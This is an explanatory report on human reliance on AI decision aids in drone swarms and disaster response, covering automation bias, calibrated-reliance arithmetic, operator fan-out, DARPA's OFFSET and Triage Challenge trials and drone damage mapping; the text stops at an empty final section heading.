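# AI in drone swarms and disaster response: military risks and measures against over-reliance on algorithms

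## What does it mean to depend on an algorithm in a military or rescue operation?

Armed forces and rescue services use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, recommend actions and coordinate drone swarms, which one person directs as a group. Users must decide how far to rely on this software, often within seconds and without being able to check its output first. Dependence on an algorithm means either that a person follows its output more often than its accuracy warrants, or that a person or unit can no longer do the work without it.

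In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied the problem through a single decision, whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy. They showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a series of aircraft and gave them 10 seconds, or 7 in some rounds, to identify each one. The cadets could judge by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail, but one of these was hidden in the harder rounds. After answering, they usually saw a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

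Suppose the cadet has answered "friendly" and the recommendation is "enemy". Whether the cadet should switch depends on how often each of them is right at this task under these conditions, and the cadet may not know either figure.

### What a decision aid does

The recommendation in that experiment stood in for a decision aid, which is software that sorts information or recommends an action that a person may accept or reject. Militaries call this a "decision-support system". *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists drone and satellite imagery, intercepted communications, location data and biometric records among the inputs. It groups the systems by output. Some describe, such as by marking vehicles on a map, some predict, such as where an enemy unit will move next, and some prescribe, by proposing a target or a weapon. A rescue service might want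 a map of collapsed buildings, a forecast of where floodwater will go, or a proposed order for searching the streets. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people over-rely more on an aid when it names a specific action than when it only supports their own analysis.

Militaries have used algorithmic aids for decades. Older ones apply fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which an officer can check by hand. Machine-learning aids extract patterns from large sets of examples, and even a specialist may be unable to trace why the software gave an image a particular label. The user then has to judge the output by the software's track record, if it has one.

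A decision aid displays its output on a screen for a person to act on, while an autonomous weapon can act without one. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an ...". The distinction is less clear in practice. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is itself a weapon system. And if an officer approves every item on a computer-generated list without looking, the system operates almost as if it were autonomous.

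### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the operator's position in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches and can stop the system, which otherwise goes ahead. When the human is out of the loop, nobody takes part in it after launch. If an operator has ten seconds to respond and does nothing, a system with a human in the loop holds fire, while one with a human on the loop fires.

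The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs these positions with the American categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, but the fit is loose. Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so a single approval can cover several strikes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers each one. The directive does not cover unarmed drones, so a search drone has no official category, although the loop terms describe its operator just as well.

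The same drone can also be described as having a human on the loop or in the loop. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final call to engage or abort, which puts a human in the loop. The human's role depends on policy as much as on engineering. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), no American rule requires a human in the loop, though officials often cite one; the directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Doctrine is moving further from the in-the-loop model. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.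 The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output.

### Relying too much and too little

Having a person in the loop guarantees little by itself, because that person may become what Nadibaidze and colleagues call a rubber stamp. The usual explanation is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated output. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. In one simulator study, for example, pilots shut down a healthy engine because an automated checklist recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses something the system did not flag. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who does not correct a drift in altitude because no alert sounds, even though the drift is visible on the altimeter. A search team makes the same mistake if it skips a street because the street is blank on the damage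 map. Errors of omission are harder to study, and the cadet experiment could measure only errors of commission.

Jovchevski and colleagues use the term "automation bias" only when operators had contrary evidence within reach and were able to check it. The term covers a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction that the instruments plainly contradict, but not a pilot who has no such evidence or an operator whose workload makes checking impossible. This excludes many ten-second decisions. The definition shifts responsibility from the operator to whoever set the pace, which seems right, but it also means that a unit can seriously over-rely on algorithms while showing very little automation bias.

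They also distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence ("weak" automation bias) from people who look at it and defer to the aid anyway ("strong"). A clearer display may help the first group but will probably do less for the second.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, is rejecting or discounting a system's advice when following it would give better results. It often begins after people see the system make a mistake. Aversion is hard to identify from behavior alone. Kahn and colleagues counted cadets' refusals of correct AI advice as aversion, but they acknowledge that some cadets may have refused because they were confident in their first answer, not because they distrusted the software. Correcting one failure does not correct the other, since the same operator can trust an aid in fog, where it performs poorly, and doubt it in clear air, where it performs well.

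The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following a system when, and only when, it is more likely to be right than the person. Researchers often score this case by case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone gives up a correct first answer for a wrong one. These scores are easy to compute afterwards, but an operator who is still deciding does not know which advice is incorrect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead measures how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compares the person's results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker.

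### Whom to believe in a disagreement

For a choice between two answers, the rule fits on one line. Let *a* be the share of cases that the person gets right alone and *r* the share that the aid gets right. Suppose that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more and no less likely. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. That one is the aid with probability r(1 − a) and the person with probability a(1 − r). So, once they disagree:

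probability that the aid is right = r(1 − a) / (r(1 − a) + a(1 − r))

The West Point cadets averaged 0.77 in their practice rounds. The table uses this average as *a* and shows the expected results over 1,000 aircraft for a good aid and a poor one.

| | Aid with r = 0.9 | Aid with r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 693 | 462 |
| Only the aid right | 207 | 138 |
| Only the person right | 77 | 308 |
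| Both wrong | 23 | 92 |
| Chance that the aid is right in a disagreement | 0.73 | 0.31 |

A cadet who disagrees with the aid should follow it if its accuracy is 0.9, but not if it is 0.6. The answer changes at the point where the aid and the person are equally accurate (*r* = *a*). Civilians of similar age and education averaged only 0.52 in the same practice rounds, barely better than chance, so even the 0.6 aid would be worth following for them, with a 0.58 chance of being right when they disagreed with it. Whether someone relies too much on a given system therefore depends partly on how accurate that person is without it.

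The table also shows a weakness in case-by-case scoring. A cadet who always follows the 0.9 aid gives up a correct answer 77 times in 1,000, and each of those would count as over-reliance. But refusing the aid would lose 207 correct answers to save those 77. The cadet's policy is therefore sound, though it makes the cadet redundant because the final answers are all the aid's. To do better than both the aid and their own unaided judgment, a person needs to know something about the particular case, for instance that this aircraft's tail is in plain view and does not match the label. Confidence is the obvious signal to use, but it is imperfect. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that siding with the more confident party is rational but does not always improve accuracy, because an AI's confidence in a single case can be misplaced.

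Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the person and the AI disagreed in about 33% of cases. The AI was right in roughly two-thirds of those disagreements, but people took its correct advice only 34% of the time.

A person's errors are seldom independent of the aid's, because both often work from the same data. Smoke across a drone's camera, for example, misleads both the classifier and the operator watching the feed. If the errors of the cadet (accuracy 0.77) and the aid (0.9) had a correlation of 0.4, disagreements would fall from 284 to about 183 in 1,000, and the aid would be right in 86% of them. Following the more accurate party when they disagree would still be correct. But cases in which both are wrong would rise from 23 to about 74 in 1,000, with no disagreement to prompt a second look. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026)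 describes the same problem with panels of AI advisers, whose users treat unanimity as stronger evidence than it is.

A second opinion also adds less when both parties tend to make the same errors. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives the example of two radiologists, each 75% accurate, who trained at the same institution. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, combining their judgements based on confidence probably cannot improve on either radiologist alone, though it can if the correlation is 0.4. People who overlook this correlation count the same evidence twice. In the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), this can make a person assisted by AI less accurate than the same person working alone.

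An aid's accuracy also changes with conditions. One that scored 0.9 in trials may score only 0.6 in dust or against decoys, and the operator should then rely on their own judgment instead, although nothing on the screen has changed. Sometimes nobody will be measuring the aid's accuracy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which Congress's watchdog questioned officials on ten military AI projects. Three of the officials did not know whether their system would be continuously monitored after deployment. The operator's accuracy changes too, and the cadets' 0.77 came from rounds with no time limit and an unobstructed view.

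A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how rare the target is. Suppose that one aircraft in ten is hostile, and that the cadet and the 0.9 aid are each as accurate on hostile aircraft as on friendly ones. When the aid labels an aircraft "hostile" and the cadet labels it "friendly", the aid is right only 23% of the time. When the labels are reversed, the aid is right 96% of the time. The 0.73 is an average over both cases. Most aircraft are not hostile and most rubble contains no survivor, so correcting for rarity will often matter more than the formula. The rule also treats all errors as equal, even though shooting down an airliner and letting a reconnaissance drone pass have different consequences.

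### Losing the skill

Over-reliance happens in a single decision, and the same person can avoid it in the next. Skill loss develops over months or years, as long use of automation reduces a person's or unit's ability to do a task unaided. In the formula, this lowers *a*. Jovchevski and colleagues treat skill loss as a separate harm and add that heavy use of decision aids can keep people from developing advanced expertise.

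Calibrated reliance does not prevent this loss of skill and may even speed it up. An operator who rightly follows an aid with 0.9 accuracy whenever the two disagree has little reason to practise. As the operator's unaided accuracy, *a*, falls, following the aid becomes even easier to justify. If jamming or a power cut then disables the aid, the operator has to work at that reduced accuracy.

### Why swarms and disaster response belong together

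Military and rescue operations use much of the same technology. Kahn and colleagues list disaster relief beside automatic target recognition among the areas where militaries are integrating algorithms. Developers can train an image classifier to find people on rooftops or vehicles, and a method for dividing an area among several drones works much the same whatever the drones are looking for. In both settings, time is short, whether a missile is approaching or someone is running out of air under a collapsed building, and smoke, darkness or broken communications degrade the information. People can die because of a wrong label or a missed one. Under these conditions, human accuracy drops and the accuracy of the aid is least certain, so findings about reliance in one setting are worth testing in the other. Not all of them will carry over, because an enemy sets out decoys and jams radios, which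 rescuers don't face in a flood.

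## How does a mixed drone swarm work, and how many drones can one person supervise?

The drones in a swarm exchange information and adjust to one another. If one crashes, another takes over its task without an order from anyone. A hundred pilots flying a hundred drones at the same town is a mass attack, although people often call it a swarm. If one of those drones crashes, its task goes undone until a pilot notices.

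A single drone can guide itself at the end of its flight. Typically a pilot picks the target through the drone's camera, and software holds the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Such a drone is not a swarm, because it needs no contact with other drones. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) puts this "last mile targeting" in a different category from swarms and argues that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another.

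### From an order to a flight path

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested large mixed swarms in mock towns on military training grounds. The program ended with an exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two teams built swarms for the program. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes Northrop Grumman's system, and *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the system built by a team under Raytheon BBN.

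In Northrop Grumman's system, several layers of software carry out a single command from the operator. If the operator asks for an overhead scan of a city block, without specifying a route, the software divides the airspace into regions and creates a job for each. A drone that takes a job runs a "move-to" routine, which uses algorithms to estimate the drone's position, plan a path and drive the motors.

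Each drone repeatedly senses its position, any obstacles and whatever the mission is looking for, and shares its position and finds. The Raytheon team's vehicles sent these reports over a cellular network to a central computer, the dispatcher, and lost contact when a building stood between them and the base station. Two drones flying side by side could not exchange warnings unless both had a connection, and Taranta and colleagues point out that this made collisions more likely. Northrop Grumman started with ordinary Wi-Fi, but the concrete buildings left large dead zones, so it switched to a mesh network, in which robots can exchange data directly.

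Each drone also needs a task. Raytheon's dispatcher picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment, while Northrop Grumman's robots carried software that bid for tasks. At an earlier OFFSET exercise, researchers tried a method, described in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), that lets the robots divide the work themselves. The operator marks areas of interest on a tablet, and each robot keeps steering toward places the group has covered too little, given those marks. In principle nobody has to watch the robots constantly, though the researchers had not yet tested how the method affects an operator's workload.

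*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) defines a drone swarm by its decentralized coordination, in which each drone follows fairly simple local rules that together produce complex group behavior. Under the classic flocking rules, for example, a drone keeps its distance from its neighbors, matches their heading and stays close to the group, without needing a plan for the whole flock. By this definition, the OFFSET swarms were only partly swarms. Raytheon's depended on its dispatcher, and Taranta and colleagues concede that "multi-robot system" is the more accurate term for theirs.

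The person in charge sets goals, areas and limits, such as boundaries that keep groups out of each other's way. Raytheon's "swarm commander" wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and chose from a menu of tactics, such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares these tactics to the plays that a quarterback selects and adjusts. The commander could choose the vehicles for a tactic or leave that to the dispatcher.

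### What a mix of drones adds and costs

A mixed swarm can divide work that no single model does well. A fixed-wing scout can search a wide area, a drone hovering above the rooftops can relay radio messages, and a larger one can carry supplies or a weapon. Raytheon's swarm combined wheeled robots with four models of small drone, priced from about $750 to $3,900. Drones with forward-facing cameras inspected walls, and those with downward-facing cameras inspected roofs. The more expensive models had enough computing power to map the inside of a building. Some mock targets required several robots with different equipment to act at the same moment.

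Mixing drone models also causes trouble. Raytheon's software matched drones to surveillance tasks by camera position, regardless of model. On November 17, with gusts of 28 miles per hour, drones of the oldest and cheapest model began falling almost immediately after launch, probably because the wind tilted them past their configured limits. After a delay in which the display showed no positions, the commander had to call back every drone of that model.

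Software also differs between members of a swarm. Northrop Grumman's robots ran two generations of the same operating framework, with a bridge to translate between them, because the newer one lacked drivers for some of the hardware. When Northrop Grumman and Raytheon flew together, Raytheon's commanders saw Northrop Grumman's vehicles as icons that listed no task or equipment and showed the battery as either empty or full. The extra data also slowed the commanders' display. The teams avoided worse confusion by each taking half of the town.

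The drawback that matters most for reliance is less obvious, and it comes from the way software fuses the reports from all the drones into one map. Longo stresses that what reaches the operator has already been filtered, scored and ranked. Suppose one drone has hovered over a hostile vehicle with a good camera, while another has glimpsed something similar through dust. Both sightings may appear on the map as the same red icon. The aid's accuracy, *r* in the earlier formula, then varies from icon to icon, and the operator cannot tell which icons are more reliable.

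OFFSET hardly tested this problem. Printed tags similar to QR codes stood in for enemies, civilians and intelligence, so the software only had to look up each tag's number. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognize real objects might misidentify them or need to display its confidence, and that either could add to the commander's workload.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work unattended and how much attention it then needs. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that it spends waiting for that attention:

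number supervised = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can fly alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to correct it, and wait time (WT) is how long the drone waits before the operator gets to it. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can deal with nine others during those 90 seconds, so the fan-out is 10 when there is no waiting. If each drone also waits 20 seconds, the fan-out drops to 90/(10 + 20) + 1, or 4.

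A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. In the example, four drones need only 40 seconds of attention in every 120, which leaves the operator 80 seconds free. The answer is still four because the formula counts a second of waiting, when the drone is performing badly, the same as a second of attention.

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four identical aircraft on a mission against air defenses. Accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. When the software ran most of the mission and the person handled exceptions, the reduction was still 36%.

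These figures are upper limits. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, ten drones with no waiting would keep the operator busy all the time, and seven would keep the operator busy 70% of the time.

Neglect time also depends partly on the person. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. In their experiment, the two most common fan-out models both predicted too many robots, and they argue that the shortfall grows as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. If the operator in the example relies on the drones too little, expecting trouble after 40 seconds and checking each one that often, the fan-out falls from 10 to 5. An operator who relies on them too much, expecting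 a drone to manage for three minutes, will leave it in difficulty for 90 seconds, which also reduces capacity.

### How swarms get around the limit

Taranta and colleagues report that earlier research found one person could command 8 to 12 robots at once. They aimed for more than 150. An operator cannot reach that number just by attending to each drone faster. Even at 10 seconds per drone, with no waiting in between, each of 150 drones would have to fly alone for almost 25 minutes, while the batteries of OFFSET's drones lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

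One person can supervise more drones by giving a single command to a whole group. If the four drones in the worked example are instead four groups of 25, the same operator supervises 100 with no more effort. This works only if software decides which drones go, what route each one takes and which gives way when two paths cross. In Raytheon's swarm, a drone with a low battery also automatically signaled for a replacement.

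The operator depends on the software for these decisions and could take them back only by dropping to a handful of drones. Cummings and Mitchell warned that people lose track of events and become prone to automation bias as software takes on more of the work. In unfamiliar conditions, they may not understand the situation well enough to tell whether the automation is working. A swarm most needs supervision in those same conditions, which is one reason engineers also build limits into the software.

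### What the OFFSET trials measured

Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. They studied two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system, over 12 shifts at the final exercise. A chest strap recorded heart rate and breathing, and a microphone recorded speech. An algorithm used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more meant overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in that range. The longest unbroken run of overload scores lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the team was restarting the system after network failures.

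The 3.1% figure is rough. No eye tracker fitted under the headset, so the researchers estimated the visual workload using a model of a person supervising one large drone, although one of the commanders considered vision the biggest part of the job. The noise meter failed on every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress probably made the physical workload look higher than it was.

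The "100" in the title includes simulated vehicles. On November 16, while DARPA's guests watched, one commander had 91 real vehicles ready and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. About 16% of the estimates in that period showed overload. After the guests left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not necessarily at the same time. Simulated vehicles are easier to manage because they never block one another and always carry out their orders. Two days later, the team set out 140 real vehicles, but two commanders shared the work.

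Northrop Grumman's team reports a larger number from the same exercise, with one user controlling 84 aerial and 90 ground vehicles, but that user did not work alone. Taranta and colleagues describe a commander who planned the mission, an operator who turned the plan into tactics, an engineer who looked after the network and the robots' condition, and an operations officer with a field crew. The team chose these roles after finding out how much one person could handle. Raytheon's commanders also had colleagues who changed batteries, watched for safety problems and passed on instructions. A ratio of 150 drones to one operator is therefore a poor guide to how many fewer people a unit would need.

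Both commanders found it a strain to pick vehicles by hand. On one early shift with real and simulated drones, the dispatcher might assign either kind, so one commander had to select only simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area. This commander described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic allocation. One of the commanders said that without it they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for anything else. When commanders picked drones by hand, the fan-out limit applied again, and they had far more drones than it allows.

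At another point the position data lagged by half a minute or more, but the team kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," the commander said. The commanders had helped build the system and knew the map was wrong, but an ordinary operator might have trusted it.

Low workload also doesn't show that a commander is in control. Adams explained in the Oregon State interview that launching a prepared mission plan hardly affected the commander's workload, because it only took the press of a button. Yet that button could send out most of the swarm, and one commander remembered high anxiety when launching a plan, because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences and the interface offered no real way to change the plan. The study measured how busy the commanders were, but it did not score their decisions or test whether they would catch errors planted in the software, so it does not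 show how much they over-relied on it.

### When the swarm changes size

Any fixed limit is also doubtful because swarms shrink and grow during a mission as batteries run out, drones crash and replacements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its color and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

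When the swarm shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than if it had been the smaller size all along. When it grew by two, they tended to report a lower one. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. With jumps of eight drones, accuracy fell when the swarm grew and rose when it shrank, but the differences in workload largely disappeared. Hunt and colleagues take this as a sign that a big change "shocks" people into a fresh start. That interpretation is generous, because they had predicted that bigger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, and the opposite happened.

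The task was also much simpler than running a mission, and software could do most of this kind of monitoring. The study is more useful as a warning to anyone who sets a maximum number of drones per operator, because the same number can be harder or easier to handle depending on what came just before. Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit impractical because the manageable number varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behavior.

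### What armed forces have in late 2026

Drones of all kinds dominate the war in Ukraine and cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The estimate does not separate swarms from individually piloted drones or drones that guide themselves over the last stretch, so it does not show how much swarming takes place. Ukraine and Russia have both set up service-level drone organizations in the past couple of years, as Ryan notes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*. Such organizations can fly very large numbers of drones without using swarms.

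Ryan quotes Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, as saying in September 2026 that new drone technology sometimes appears before the purchase of the previous generation is complete. A force that buys at this pace ends up with many models and software versions, whether or not it wants a mixed fleet. Its operators also have little time to learn how reliable each version is.

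On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that it was still a year away. Project Agincourt, the effort to prepare for it, has a deadline of October 1, 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can establish the command under existing law, but that its commander would need Senate confirmation and its planned budget and purchasing powers may require legislation. A Senate defense bill includes a similar command under another name.

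The Army has been the most specific about what it wants. Its October 1 guidance calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems, long-range fires, and teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles by fiscal year 2028. Any of these could involve swarms, but National Law Review's summary does not list swarms as a category. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does mention them by name. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"* describes the strategy's "Swarm Forge" project as a competition in which combat units and technology companies look for new ways to fight with and against AI.

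## How is AI used in disaster response, and how do its risks differ from those in war?

After a hurricane, AI can help emergency managers work out which buildings are damaged, where people are trapped, who is worst hurt and where to send the few crews they have. The best evidence from real disasters is on damage mapping. Most of the other evidence comes from exercises and simulations.

### From drone images to a damage map

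After both hurricanes, a Florida state drone team photographed some of the affected areas, and researchers at Texas A&M University ran the pictures through a damage classifier. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes this as the first operational use of such a system on drone images in a federally declared disaster. Others had already used similar models on satellite images, including after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Drone teams at recent disasters had collected between 47 and 369 gigabytes of pictures a day, far more than the specialists on the scene could review.

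Mapping software first stitches the photographs into one image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The researchers lay building outlines from an existing database over this image. The model gives each pixel inside an outline a damage level, and the software adds up the pixels to give each building one label. Emergency managers receive a colored map or a list of street addresses.

The system labeled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. In tests on four disasters that were not in its training data, it had a macro F1 score of 0.554, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.175. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it detects, and "macro" means every damage level counts equally, however rare. Labels with this score need checking, and the researchers inspected all of them by hand before passing them on. They acknowledge that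 manual checking won't work in future disasters if no researchers are available.

*Challenges and Research Directions* (2025), by Manzini, Perali and colleagues, describes problems with the system in the field. At Dekle Beach, the drone team shrank its pictures to send them over a weak connection. When the researchers later ran the full-size pictures, 82.6% of the buildings got a different label. Building outlines that did not line up with the picture changed 39.1% of the labels. These comparisons seem to cover only 46 buildings, and they count changed labels, not errors. Still, labels that change with file size are not a reliable guide to a building's condition. The researchers recognized the bad output and withheld it, but an emergency manager looking at a colored map would probably not have noticed the problem.

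The pictures took about a day to reach the researchers, so a faster model would have made little difference. The delay also means that people usually have time to check a damage map, whereas the West Point cadets made their decisions in ten seconds.

Nobody knows how well the labels match the real damage, because the training labels also come from people looking at pictures from above. In *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025), Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues compared the labels people gave 15,814 buildings in drone images with those they gave the same buildings in satellite images. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and those from satellite images showed significantly less damage. Without an inspection on the ground, nobody can tell which label is right. Both could be wrong, since a flood can ruin the inside of a house and leave the roof intact. The score of 0.554 therefore measures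 agreement with human labelers, and agreement with the real damage could be higher or lower.

Mistakes like these have already done harm without any AI. After Hurricane Laura hit Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, people misjudged the damage in drone images, so repairable houses were demolished. Having relied too much on the images, the agencies involved then refused to use virtual inspections in future disasters.

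When the Texas A&M team trained 91 emergency staff from 57 agencies, the staff asked only one question about how well the model performed. Most of their other questions were about whether its output would fit their existing procedures. Manzini and colleagues conclude that researchers need measures closer to what users care about, such as faster and better decisions. That is reasonable, but staff who don't know how often the model is right will struggle to judge when to overrule it.

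### Finding the casualties

A damage map shows where to look, but not who is there. The Triage Challenge, a three-year competition run by DARPA, tested robots that search for injured people and assess them from a distance. RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won a $1.5 million prize when the competition ended in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. Its drones searched open ground, and three robot dogs looked inside buildings and under vehicles. *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (Herschbach, 2026) reports that medics got a map on a tablet, with a colored pin for each casualty.

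RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026). But team members steered the robots by hand for almost 40% of each run. The comparison group was only two medics, according to TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, so some of the gain may come from having more people and cameras on the job.

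The result also covers only misses, not false alarms, such as a pin that sends a medic to an empty room. In 2025, DARPA did deduct points when teams identified injuries incorrectly. Performance in DARPA's *systems competition* also depended on the scene. That year's winner, DART, scored 536 points in a simulated attack on a C-130 aircraft but only 192 in a night ambush.

### Deciding whom to treat first

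Triage means deciding who gets help first when there isn't enough for everyone. RoboScout's robot dogs point a camera at a person's forehead and cheeks, where the color of the skin changes slightly with each heartbeat, and software calculates the pulse rate from those changes. A 3D camera tracks chest movement to measure breathing, and other models look for wounds. A program then uses these results to set each person's priority for evacuation.

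These measurements are unreliable. Longo cites a study of heart-rate readings from drones in which the average error was 14.3 beats per minute and a third of the recordings gave no usable result. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected performance. DARPA's tests could only partly cover these problems because the casualties were healthy actors, who could not fake an abnormal pulse. For the vital-signs test, the organizers brought in athletes on exercise bikes and endurance athletes with resting heart rates of about 40 beats per minute. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* reports that the program's manager, Jeremy Pamplin, wants the models checked on data from real trauma patients because teams trained them mostly in simulated conditions.

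A wound can also be hidden from the camera. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a RoboScout rehearsal in which a medic went to treat a manikin for a severed arm, cut off its clothes and discovered heavy bleeding from the thigh. Reassessing casualties helps find hidden injuries. In the final, the team stopped treatment five minutes before the end to review its priorities and found three cases of hidden internal bleeding. DART's drones were very fast but could assess each casualty only once.

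The U.S. Army has tried wearable sensors instead. At an exercise in Poland in May 2026, medics attached sensors from six companies to casualties at the point of injury. Hepburn reports in *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army’s Innovation Engine* that evaluators looked at whether the devices could pick up internal bleeding and other conditions that are hard to detect early. A sensor on the body avoids many of the camera's problems, but someone has to reach the casualty to attach it, so it can't help people who haven't been found.

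### Sending the crews

Software that assigns crews would need the damage map, each casualty's priority, calls for help and each crew's position. It would produce a ranked list of places or an order for each crew. Any mistake in this information carries over into the output. If the damage map wrongly shows a street as intact, the street drops down the list, and a dispatcher who sees only the ranking can't tell why.

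There is little evidence on how such software performs. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing it. The study tests a chain of five decisions about whether a social media post about the disaster is informative, what kind of need it shows, and how bad the damage is in the post, in a satellite image and in a drone image. A separate classifier gives confidence scores for each decision. A decision program, trained by trial and error, uses these scores to choose between answering and requesting more data. It gains one point for a right answer, loses one for a request, and loses five for a wrong answer, which also ends the run.

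The study also had 61 people answer the same kinds of questions in a web application. Twelve worked in rescue or relief, 30 were volunteers and 19 had lived through a disaster. The program was right 88% of the time and the people 63%. Most of that lead came from the classifiers, since using only each classifier's top answer gave 82%.

The people did not see the classifiers' scores, so the experiment compares software with unaided humans. It doesn't show whether people would do better with the software's help, or whether they would follow its mistakes. It also tests only the labelling of posts and pictures, not decisions about where to send crews. The posts all come from disasters in 2017.

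The option to ask for more data is also unrealistic. A real manager would ask for another look at the same street, but in the simulation the request brings up a random new item. People used the option in about 10% of cases. The trained program never did, which is sensible in the simulation but could be disastrous in a real decision about a collapsed building based on a single look.

The classifiers that matter most for rescue are also the weakest. One detected only 47% of destroyed buildings in drone images, and the other detected 51% of posts about injured, dead or missing people.

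Dcruz and colleagues report that the program got the perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 runs, which would put its average above 4, yet they give an average of 1.4. They also suggest that people grew less accurate with practice because of "disaster fatigue". They base this on the one person in each group who completed the most runs, and the volunteer among them was slightly more accurate than volunteers as a whole. The study shows that software can beat unaided people at sorting disaster images and posts, but it is weak evidence for letting software run a rescue.

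### People the sensors cannot see

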